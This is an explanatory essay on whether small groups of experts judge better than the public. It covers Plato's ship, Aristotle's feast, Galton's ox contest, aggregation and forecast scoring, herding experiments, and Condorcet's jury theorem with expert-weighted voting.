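# Can a small group of experts reach better judgements than the public?

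## What is being compared when a few experts are set against the public?

People have argued since at least the fourth century BCE over whether a few knowledgeable people judge better than the public. The argument belongs to both epistemology, the study of knowledge, and political theory, because whoever judges better may seem to have a claim to decide. Supporters of epistocracy want to give more political power to people judged more knowledgeable. Epistemic democrats hold that democracy deserves support partly because it tends to reach good decisions. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have tested parts of the dispute with guessing games, forecasting contests and mathematics, and their results depend a good deal on which groups they compare.

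Plato made the case for the few with a story about a ship. In *The Republic* he describes a captain who is taller and stronger than his crew but rather deaf, short-sighted and not much good at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They insist that steering can't be taught and are ready to kill anyone who says it can. They drug the captain and seize the ship. A true pilot has to study the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, but this crew would call him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. Socrates tells the story to explain why cities find philosophers useless, and he blames the people who will not use them. Plato is claiming both that steering is a skill most people lack and that those who lack it are bad at recognising who has it. A reader can accept the first claim and still think that a crew could learn to recognise a good navigator.

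In the *Politics*, Aristotle suggests that ordinary people who come together may be better than the few best, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than one that a single person funds (Hatzistavrou, 2021, *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*). Each brings some virtue and practical wisdom, and together they resemble one human being with many feet, hands and senses. He thinks the many also judge music and poetry better, because different people judge different parts and all of them judge the whole. He did not think this was true of every crowd, and remarked that some differ little from beasts. Later in the same chapter he likens the judgement of the many to impure food, which may need mixing with pure food before it nourishes anyone. Hatzistavrou points out that this comparison is hard to reconcile with the feast.

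People still make both arguments. *Experts in Politics* (Lane, 2024) begins with the philosopher David Estlund's question about life-and-death medical decisions, "what could be stupider than holding a vote?", and with a *New Yorker* cartoon in which an airline passenger wants a show of hands on whether he should take over from the pilots. By contrast, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) that randomly chosen citizens should take over decisions from elected politicians, drawing partly on research into how well groups judge.

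### Who counts as an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines experts as people who hold more true beliefs and fewer false ones about their field than the vast majority of people do, and who can apply that knowledge to new questions. Somebody who had memorised a medical encyclopaedia but could not diagnose a new patient would lack that second ability. Goldman also requires experts to meet a minimum standard. If nearly everyone is full of errors about a subject, a person who avoids a few of them is not yet an expert. He counts a scholar who knows all the evidence and everybody's opinion of it, but is largely wrong about the main questions, as an expert only in a weak sense.

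It is not obvious where to put the cut-off for expertise. *What Do Experts Know* points out that anyone who has taken a college chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people, yet few of them are chemists. It suggests that one solution might be to require a very high rank, perhaps the 99.99th percentile. But for the dispute between the few and the many, the exact cut-off matters less than the size of the gap. The question is whether there is an epistemic asymmetry, a lasting difference between two groups in how reliably they reach true beliefs on some subject. For that purpose, an expert can be anyone who answers new questions in a field correctly more often than most people, whatever their credentials.

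Diplomas, fame and office are not part of this definition. Goldman distinguishes real experts from reputational ones, whom the public widely believes to be experts whether or not they are. He treats credentials as a kind of agreement, in which established members of a field certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. Such agreement is good evidence of expertise if the field is sound, but astrologers can certify one another in the same way. Holding office is even less closely tied to knowledge, since a health minister can have full power to decide about vaccines without knowing any medicine, while Plato's true pilot has the knowledge but no power.

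Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik have argued that, on matters affecting the public's interests, nobody can be an expert without the public's trust. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that a person with a better view of something is better placed to report on it even if nobody listens. Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom no one believed, was still correct. He adds that if large parts of a population trusted creationists and Darwinists equally, both would be authorities while contradicting each other. Watson seems right about this. Trust cannot make an answer correct, though it decides whether a correct answer has any effect, which matters enormously in politics.

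### One expert, many experts, or an authority

Aristotle asked whether the many or the few should rule, but Hatzistavrou observes that his illustrations compare the many with one person. Hatzistavrou takes him to intend the same conclusion about a small group. That needs a separate argument, because a dinner made by five good cooks is harder to beat than a dinner made by one.

People in the modern debate likewise shift between at least three comparisons. Sometimes they compare a single expert with the average of a crowd's answers. Sometimes they compare a group of experts, who can also pool what they know, with a group of laypeople. And sometimes they compare an authority that decides for everyone with a system in which many people decide and correct one another.

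The answers can differ even within one small case. Suppose that the farmers of a valley want to know the best day to sow their wheat, which for the valley as a whole is on average 10 April. One agronomist says 16 April, six days out. Two hundred farmers each name a day, and their answers average 14 April, so the crowd beats the agronomist. Now bring in four more agronomists. The average of all five is 11 April, and the experts beat the crowd. Impressed, the ministry orders every farm to sow on 11 April. But half the farms lie on a warm slope, where the best day is 31 March, and half on a cold one, where it is 20 April. The order is eleven days late on one side of the valley and nine days early on the other. Farmers left to themselves, who know their own slope and can see whose wheat came up last year, might well get within three or four days. The ministry had the best estimate of anybody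 and would still get the worse harvest. (If the danger were a blight that spreads from any field sown too early, a single order might win after all.)

So a result about one of these comparisons does not carry over to the others without further argument. Much of the best-known evidence for crowds compares them with a single expert or a single ordinary judge. Dietrich and List (2026) write in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that combining many judgements can track the truth better than asking one individual alone. The simplest form of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, likewise compares a majority with one of its own members.

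Landemore's political proposal needs more support than evidence that groups outperform individuals. *Policy by the People*, Porter's largely sympathetic review of her book, describes the underlying research as showing that groups are often better at making decisions than individuals. But a parliament is also a group, so preferring a citizens' assembly requires evidence comparing the two, and giving the assembly final power requires evidence of how it would perform with that authority. Porter notes that French and Irish assemblies made impressive recommendations, which governments were free to adopt or not, and he would like to see an assembly succeed with the final say over a pressing national question. Landemore's earlier book does compare groups. According to The Living Library's *Democratic Reason*, it argues the stronger thesis that inclusive deliberation with majority rule beats decision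 by one person or a small group. That thesis needs its own evidence, which a crowd's estimate of an ox's weight does not provide.

Plato makes a similar leap from the opposite side. There is little doubt that a trained pilot steers better than an untrained sailor, but the conclusion that he should command the ship, with nobody able to overrule him, is a claim about authority. It depends on how the crew would choose him and what would happen when he was wrong.

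### What makes a judgement right

We can ask whether experts or the public judge better only if there is a correct answer to judge by. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*, quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who in 1986 made "an independent standard of correct decisions" the first element of any view on which voting finds the truth. He called the standard independent because neither the current consensus nor the result of the vote settles what is correct. If the right policy were just whatever the majority chose, the majority could never be mistaken or show any skill, so its judgement could not be compared with the experts'.

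Guesses about an ox's weight are easy to judge because the ox has a weight before anyone guesses, and people who disagree about everything else can still check it on a scale. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates contrasts this kind of question with moral ones. He says that people can settle disagreements about number, size or weight by calculating, measuring or weighing, but the disagreements that make them enemies are about what is just or unjust, good or evil, and they have no such instrument for those.

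Most policies involve both questions of fact and questions of value. Epidemiologists can study the difficult factual question of how many infections a month of closed schools would prevent, but they cannot measure how much lost schooling is worth accepting to prevent them. Lane quotes Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, admitting in 2023 that people in public health attach infinite value to saving a life and zero value to the disruption of everybody else's. Watson gives the example of a surgeon who recommends an operation that would relieve a patient's chronic pain but keep her from travelling to see her grandchildren for six months. The patient can believe everything the surgeon says about the pain and still sensibly refuse.

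This suggests a division of labour in which citizens choose the ends and experts advise on the means. It also answers part of Plato's story because, as the philosopher James Altham remarked, knowing how to navigate does not give anyone the right to decide where the ship should go. Aristotle went further and argued that the user of a thing can judge it better than its maker, as the person who lives in a house can judge it better than the builder, and the guest can judge a feast better than the cook. This is consistent with Goldman's test, by which the guests are the experts on whether a dinner pleases them.

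Lane herself thinks this division is too simple, and she has a point. Passengers cannot choose sensibly among harbours until somebody tells them which ones the ship can reach and at what risk, and what they learn may change where they want to go. People also dispute how much of politics has a right answer. In a 2026 debate, Wisdom of Crowds' *What If We Fired All the Politicians*, Landemore held that most disagreements can be solved once people sit down together with the right information, even on a moral question such as euthanasia. Osita Nwanevu answered that many of the deepest conflicts are about values. Even if Landemore is right that such questions have better and worse answers, there is no scale to check them against, so nobody can build up a record of correct answers about justice as a forecaster can about rain. The hard evidence on experts and crowds therefore comes almost entirely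 from questions of fact.

### Combining judgements and scoring them

A crowd has no collective opinion until somebody combines the opinions of its members. Aggregation means doing this by a rule, which Dietrich and List define as a function that takes a list of individual judgements and returns one collective judgement. The mean, the median and the majority vote are all such rules. If five people guess 2, 3, 4, 5 and 86, the mean is 20 and the median, the middle guess, is 4, so the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of people. Dictatorship is also a rule, which returns the same person's answer every time. Asking a single expert can therefore be seen as an extreme way of weighting a group, in which one member gets all the weight.

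Aggregation can also produce a view that no sensible individual would hold. Dietrich and List imagine three economists who each estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and total output, which must equal the product of the first two. Each economist's estimates meet this condition. But the median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers multiply to €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion.

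Deliberation is a different process, in which people exchange reasons before the group settles on an answer. It can spread a fact that only one member knew, or one member's mistake, to the rest of the group. Modern advocates of deliberation often cite Aristotle's feast, but Hatzistavrou reads the passage as describing aggregation, in which each of the many judges from experience and the city combines their judgements.

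There are good ways to score forecasts. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The meteorologist Brier (1950) checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

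A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1.

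Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system". Squaring the gap achieves this because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says so, and a worse 0.30 if she says 100%.

Brier also printed ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the real forecasts scored just under 0.10 because the forecaster could tell the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well. Brier reported these scores as 0.42 and 0.19 because his original formula adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score and makes the worst possible one 2. Researchers still use both versions, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 in some studies and 0.5 in others.

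## Why can the average of many poor guesses beat a good one?

The best-known example of a crowd outdoing its members comes from a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and put the other 787 in order. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds (0.8%) above the actual dressed weight of 1,198 pounds.

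Galton's figures for the middle guess, the ox's weight and the error were all slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, an error of 11 pounds. Galton had copied the weight down wrongly in his draft, and someone trying to make the sums agree then changed the wrong number. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly what the ox weighed, but Galton published it only after a reader of *Nature* wrote in to say he wished he had seen it.

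Galton thought the average entrant was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Another reader, Perry-Coste (1907), replied in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that most of the entrants were probably butchers, farmers or others whose work involved judging the weight of cattle. He knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was already among the best judges in his district. Galton answered that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, that the wildest guesses were too far off to come from experts, and that people who know little about horses still bet on them. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards ask for the entrant's occupation.

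So the ox contest is weak evidence about laypeople. Half of the guesses were within 40 pounds of the true weight, an error of little more than 3% at most, so they were hardly poor. Some entrants did much worse (one in twenty guessed below 1,074 pounds), but the average of all the guesses was exactly right. One entrant also guessed the correct weight, 1,197 pounds, but nobody could have known beforehand which guess to trust.

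### The error and the spread

Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Call the true value T, any one person's guess x, and the mean of all the guesses m. Each person's error then splits into two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

The first part is the person's distance from the crowd, and the second is the crowd's distance from the truth. Now square both sides and average over everybody. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − T), but this averages to zero because the guesses above the mean exactly balance those below it. That leaves the average individual squared error equal to the average squared distance from the mean, or spread, plus the crowd's squared error. Rearranged:

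crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the guesses

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The mean guess is 105, and the guesses are 25, 5 and 20 away from it, so their spread, the average squared distance from the mean, is (625 + 25 + 400)/3 = 350. The squared error of the mean guess is the difference, 375 − 350 = 25, which matches its error of 5. The mean is closer to the true value than any of the three guesses because one was too low and two were too high.

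The social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem. It holds for any set of guesses, whether or not the people who made them are independent, honest or skilled. Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. The same is true of probability forecasts, since the Brier score is a squared error. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. They score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the spread.

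It is tempting to read the identity as advice to collect as many different opinions as possible. But the two terms on the right are not independent of each other. Add a fourth person to the example, who guesses 185. The spread more than quadruples, from 350 to 1,462.5, but the average individual squared error rises from 375 to 2,087.5. The new mean is 125, and the crowd is now 25 out instead of 5. A fourth guess of 85 would have brought the mean to exactly 100. So what matters is whether a newcomer's error offsets the errors already there, and nobody can check that until they know the answer. Nor does the identity promise that the mean will beat the best member, or an expert who never joined the crowd. (It also concerns only the spread of numerical guesses, and not the variety of methods in the model of problem-solving that Page built with Lu Hong.)

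### Errors that go together

How much a larger crowd helps depends on how people err. Suppose that nobody leans high or low on average, that each person's guesses typically miss by σ (the standard deviation of the errors), and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The errors are unrelated when ρ is 0 and identical when it is 1.

The variance of the mean of n guesses is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the total comes to

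σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the crowd grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. Correlated errors therefore set a floor of σ√ρ under the crowd's typical error. If each layperson typically misses by 20, the average of the crowd typically misses by this much:

| Number of laypeople | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
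| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 11.0 |

If these laypeople's errors are uncorrelated, the average of four guesses ties with one unbiased expert who typically misses by 10, and the average of five beats her. If the correlation is 0.3, the crowd's typical error never falls below about 11, so she beats a crowd of any size. Under these assumptions, a large enough crowd can beat her only if the correlation is below 0.25, the square of the ratio of her typical error to a single layperson's.

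Such correlations arise easily. Dietrich and List point out that people may have talked to one another, relied on some of the same evidence, or judged under the same conditions. For example, a thick coat makes an ox look heavier to everyone at the show.

Experts are also prone to shared errors, possibly more so than laypeople, because they may have read the same textbooks and use the same data. Five experts who each miss by 10 and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 will together miss by about 9.2, barely better than one expert alone. Five laypeople with independent errors would do slightly better, missing by about 8.9. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would miss by only about 6.6.

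All this assumes that nobody's guesses are consistently too high or too low. If many judges err in the same direction, as people may on political questions, the crowd's squared error includes the full square of that shared bias, no matter how many people join.

### A thousand questions

The ox is only one example, so it cannot show how often crowds do well, and researchers are more likely to retell the successes. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tried to get round this by testing 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 domains. Student volunteers collected the questions, which ranged from the populations of countries and the breeds of dogs to Amazon prices, calories and future events. The researchers recruited 1,707 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gathered about 510,000 answers. They took the crowd's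 answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice ones.

In the groups that saw nobody else's answers, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones. The crowd did better than the typical participant, but about a third of people came closer than it did on a typical numerical question. The multiple-choice figure understates the crowd's performance, because everyone with the right answer shares the same rank. If 90 people out of 100 are right and the crowd is right too, it ranks at about the 55th percentile. The crowd got 72% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

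Over a set of 20 questions, the crowd did far better, ranking at the 86th percentile in numerical domains and the 87th in multiple-choice ones. People who beat the crowd on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd rarely did very badly on any question.

How much the crowd gained from being scored on a whole set of questions instead of single ones depended on whether some people were reliably better than others. When Simoiu and colleagues scored it this way on retail prices, which hardly anybody estimated consistently well, the crowd rose 32 percentile points. It rose only 13 on the populations of countries, because the same people kept doing well and the median could not beat them. Even an ordinary online sample therefore contained some experts on population, whatever their credentials. The experiment did not recruit specialists, so it does not show how the crowd would have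 compared with a demographer.

### When the judges can see or hear each other

People rarely judge independently, because they read the same polls and reviews and ask each other what they think. This influence can spread good information, but it can also cause herding, in which people follow one another's answers and repeat one another's mistakes.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and seated each student in a closed cubicle. The students answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (the answer is 198), and gave five successive estimates for each. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average after every round, all twelve estimates, or no information about the others' answers. The researchers paid them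 for accuracy but not for agreement.

Seeing other people's estimates made the students' own estimates converge strongly, but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, yet the students became more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that even mild influence undermines the wisdom of crowds, but their own results can be interpreted more favourably. By the identity above, if the spread falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall by as much as the spread. So the students' own estimates improved on average, and the group's estimate got no worse. An outsider is worse off, though, if they see twelve confident people in close agreement and take the agreement as evidence that they are right.

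Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether it matters who can see whose estimates. Online participants in 34 groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of gumballs in a jar. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In decentralised networks, everybody saw the estimates of an equal number of others. In centralised networks, some people had far more influence than the rest. People in the control condition revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

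In the decentralised networks, the group's average became more accurate after people saw each other's estimates. According to Becker's dissertation (2018), the result in the centralised networks depended on how accurate the central people were. Decentralised networks can improve the average because people close to the truth tend to revise their estimates less than people far from it. Suppose the answer is 100 and two people guess 105 and 150, for an average of 127.5. If the first stands firm and the second moves halfway towards the first, the average falls to about 116. Neither has learned anything new about the question, but the better guess now has more weight. If the person who guessed 150 had stood firm and the other had moved halfway, the average would have risen to about 139.

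Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people explain their answers to each other, which neither earlier experiment did. For *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, they asked an audience of 5,180 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires to answer eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with twenty seconds for each. People then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

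The average of four group answers, which took twenty people to produce, had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 separate first guesses. One group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first guesses, so the gain came from combining several discussions. After the discussions, individuals' errors fell by 31% on average. On the questions that nobody had discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The group comparison rests on only four questions and, because many answer sheets were missing, on 280 complete groups out of a possible 946. But Navajas and colleagues later ran 20 more groups in a laboratory, and the average of four of those groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium.

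The researchers also checked whether the groups were just averaging in a better way. They tried seven simple rules, including taking the median and following the most confident member, and the groups did better than all of them. In the laboratory, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their answers. After discussion, answers varied less within each group but more between groups. The groups stayed different because they never met, and those differences could still cancel out when the researchers averaged the groups' answers.

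The three experiments conflict less than they seem to. The students in Zurich saw only numbers, while the audience in Buenos Aires could exchange facts and arguments in separate groups. Becker and colleagues also showed people only numbers, but they measured the arithmetic mean, whereas Lorenz and colleagues had to use logarithms because a few of their students' guesses were enormous. Even in Zurich, the group's error fell slightly when people saw the average, though Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this was a peculiarity of their questions. Most students guessed too low, and the inflated average pulled their guesses up.

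Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022). They found that the distribution of the first guesses explains much of the disagreement. Equal influence works better when the guesses cluster symmetrically. But if a few guesses are absurdly high, they pull a plain average far up, and a group that relies heavily on one randomly chosen member can do better, because that member is unlikely to have made one of those guesses.

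A crowd can also do worse when people see its answer so far before giving their own. Simoiu and colleagues tested this in another part of their experiment. On single questions, the crowd's average rank dropped by about three points for both types of question. Over whole multiple-choice domains, it dropped from the 87th percentile to the 80th. If the first three people, who had seen no earlier answers, were wrong, the crowd did not recover. Showing people the three most recent or three most confident answers instead made no significant difference. Many review sites display the average rating before asking for a new one, much like the version of the experiment that lowered the crowd's rank.

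Panels of experts can herd too. Suppose five economists privately estimate a quantity whose true value is 100 as 88, 96, 103, 107 and 121. The mean is 103. If the most senior economist, who estimated 121, speaks first and the other four each move halfway towards her, the estimates become 104.5, 108.5, 112, 114 and 121, with a mean of 112. The range is half as wide as before and no longer contains the true value, but a minister listening to them would think they had become more certain.

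Lorenz and colleagues warn governments of this danger, though they tested only students and argued that the result also applies to specialists. They also found that the damage was smaller on easier questions and when people were more confident, so experts on familiar ground may follow one another less than the students did. But governments tend to convene panels for hard questions, where experts may be less protected. The chair can easily guard against this by collecting everyone's estimate in writing before anybody speaks.

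### Medians, outliers and answers that clash

The mean guess matched the ox's weight exactly, but if one entrant had written a million pounds on his card, the mean would have more than doubled, to about 2,470 pounds. The median would have moved by at most one place in the list. Dietrich and List explain that the median depends only on the order of the guesses, so an extreme guess counts for no more than any other guess on the same side of the median.

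When the Zurich students first estimated the number of assaults in Switzerland in 2006, their mean guess was 135,051, while the true figure was 9,272. Their median guess was 4,000, which was still far off but much closer. The median reduces the effect of a few extreme guesses, but it will still be too low if most people guess too low, and it fell below the truth on all six questions.

Dietrich and List give two further reasons to prefer the median to the mean. First, an expert who thinks her colleagues' estimates are too low can raise the mean by exaggerating her own, but she cannot raise the median this way because her honest estimate is already above it. Second, the median does not depend on the scale. Seismologists who average their estimates of an earthquake's severity will get different results on a linear scale and a logarithmic one, but the middle estimate comes from the same person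 on both.

The median can still give contradictory answers to linked questions, as it did for Dietrich and List's three economists. One of them had the middle estimate of both output per worker and the number of workers but the lowest estimate of total output, so multiplying the two medians gave the lowest total rather than the median. The means also conflict, since multiplying mean output per worker by the mean number of workers gives €3,090 billion, while the mean estimate of total output is about €3,016 billion.

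Majority votes on yes-or-no questions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one expert believes that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050 and that this would leave the Arctic Ocean ice-free, so she expects an ice-free ocean. A second agrees about the gases but denies that they would have this effect. A third accepts the effect but doubts that the gases will reach that level. Neither of them expects an ice-free ocean. So a majority accepts the forecast about the gases and a majority accepts their effect, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two.

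Dietrich and List prove that no clever rule can avoid this altogether. Whenever three or more questions constrain one another in this way, no method can meet six conditions at once:

- it accepts any set of individually consistent opinions;
- it always returns a consistent answer;
- it treats all the judges alike;
- it treats rival answers alike;
- it settles each question using only the opinions on that question;
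- it keeps its answer when one more person comes round to it.

Following a single expert avoids contradictions as long as she is consistent herself, but it breaks the third condition, because nobody else's opinion counts.

Dietrich and List suggest giving up the fifth condition instead. The panel can choose some questions as premises, take the median on those, and calculate the rest. If the three economists use output per worker and the number of workers as premises, they get a total output of €2,756 billion. If they use total output and the number of workers, the total is €2,900 billion and output per worker rises from €106,000 to about €111,500, although none of them has changed an estimate.

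## When does a majority vote of the many beat a vote of the few?

Courts, parliaments and referendums mostly choose between options, so they count votes instead of averaging guesses. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, analysed such votes in 1785. According to Owen, Grofman and Feld, he wanted to know under what conditions the majority decision of an assembly or tribunal is probably true. His answer, Condorcet's jury theorem, concerns a choice between two options, of which exactly one is correct. It makes two assumptions:

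- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and p is greater than 1/2.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.

When voters choose independently between two options and each has the same probability p of being right, the effect of group size depends on p. If p is above 1/2, the majority becomes more likely to be right as an odd-numbered group grows, and the probability that it is right approaches 1. If p is below 1/2, larger groups do worse, and that probability approaches zero.

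The voters behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct side slightly more than half the time. If p, each voter's chance of being correct, is 51%, then about 51% of the votes in a large electorate will be correct, which is enough for a majority. This share typically differs from 51% by about 1.6 percentage points among 1,001 voters, but by only 0.5 points among 10,001, so the larger electorate is much less likely to choose the wrong answer.

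Every increase in size helps because the new members overturn more wrong verdicts than correct ones. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two equally good experts join, they can change the result only when the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. They overturn a correct verdict 1.5% of the time (0.384 × 0.2²) and a wrong one 6.1% of the time (0.096 × 0.8²), so the majority's accuracy rises to 94.2%. If p is each member's chance of being right, corrections outnumber new mistakes by p to 1 − p, here four to one, and the ratio is the same whenever two members join an odd-sized group.

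| Voters | Each is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 80% | 94.2% |
| 1,001 | 51% | about 74% |
| 4,001 | 51% | about 90% |
| 10,001 | 51% | about 98% |
| 10,001 | 49% | about 2% |

A majority vote of roughly 4,000 people who are each right 51% of the time can match three good experts, and a larger crowd can beat them. But if each person is right only 49% of the time, the majority of that larger crowd is almost always wrong. It therefore matters a great deal whether the public is better than chance on political questions, which only evidence can settle.

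Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 voters each had a 51% chance of being right, the majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987, or wrong in about one of every eight billion decisions. No real electorate is that reliable, so they doubt the assumptions behind the calculation.

### How much an expert's vote should count

The table sets experts against the public, but a society could also combine their votes. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best way to do this when votes are independent and both options are equally likely beforehand. Each voter should get a weight proportional to

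log(p/(1 − p))

An expert who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to vote for the correct option as for the wrong one, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by four. The vote of someone who is right 51% of the time multiplies the odds by 51/49, or about 1.04. If votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms can be added as weights. The expert's weight is ln(4) ≈ 1.386 and the other voter's is ln(51/49) ≈ 0.040, so the expert counts for about 35 such voters.

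Her vote balances a *lead* of 35 votes. If 2,001 people split 1,018 to 983, that narrow lead is as good a reason for choosing an option as her opinion is. But she is more accurate than a majority vote among 35 of these people, which would be right about 55% of the time. It takes about 1,770 of them to match her 80%.

Suppose the three experts vote along with 4,001 members of the public, and each group alone would be right about 90% of the time. If every vote counts equally, the experts hardly affect the result. But if each expert's vote counts as 35 votes, the combined vote is right about 96% of the time. Ignoring either the public or the experts' greater skill would therefore throw away useful information. With 10,001 members of the public, the same weights raise accuracy only from about 98% to 99%. Shapley and Grofman also note that simple majority rule may be close to the best rule in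 large groups.

In a small group, it can be best to let one person decide. If three voters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, Shapley and Grofman show that the third voter's vote should count for more than the other two combined, so she should decide alone. A simple majority would be right only 67% of the time. But if the weakest voter improves to 65%, the majority is right 72% of the time, which is more often than she is. For the same reason, a handful of people who are each right 51% of the time should never overrule an expert who is right 80% of the time, but a large public sometimes should.

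Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate each voter is. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, suggest estimating a person's accuracy from how often she agrees with the majority, much as a teacher could mark a true-or-false exam without an answer key. This works if the majority is usually right and people err independently. If most of them share a mistake, the method gives more weight to people who make it than to those who avoid it.

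### When the same evidence misleads everyone

Votes cast by secret ballot may still be dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, and that these limit the accuracy of majority votes as well as averages.

Even slight dependence between voters can undo the theorem's conclusion that a large majority is almost certain to be right. Grofman and colleagues consider voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader no better than themselves. If they are right 60% of the time on their own but copy the leader 20% of the time, a large electorate is right only 60% of the time, because the voters who copy the leader decide the result. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that a large crowd becomes almost certain to be right only if each voter's chance of copying is below 1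 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that a voter is right alone. For voters who are right 51% of the time, this limit is about 2%. If each of 10,001 such voters copied the leader just 5% of the time, the majority would be right about 51% of the time, instead of 98% if they all voted independently.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's main objection applies even when voters don't copy one another. They imagine a government in late 2007 asking economists whether a recession is coming, and preventing them from talking to one another. The economists still see the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories, so if one economist is wrong, the others probably are too.

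We could restore independence by holding these shared causes fixed. Once we know what evidence all the economists saw and which theories they shared, learning that one was wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong. But then we also have to assume that each economist is better than chance on this particular question, and the evidence may be misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Jurors may be right in most trials and still nearly all be wrong in this one. Condorcet's proof needs voters to be both independent and competent, but independence is plausible only within a single question, where we can't assume voters are competent just because they are usually right across many questions.

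A larger group can do worse even when its members are right more often than not on average. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, each person has a 99% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 49% chance on the hard half. One person is therefore right 74% of the time across all the questions. A majority of 1,001 people is right only about 63% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 51%, because the larger group gets nearly all the hard questions wrong.

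Their revised theorem still assumes that votes on each question are independent, but it allows voters to be worse than chance on some questions. It requires questions that voters get right 60% of the time to be at least as common as those they get right 40% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of percentages equally far above and below 50%. The example above does not meet this condition because voters are right 49% of the time on half the questions, and there are no questions on which they are right 51% of the time.

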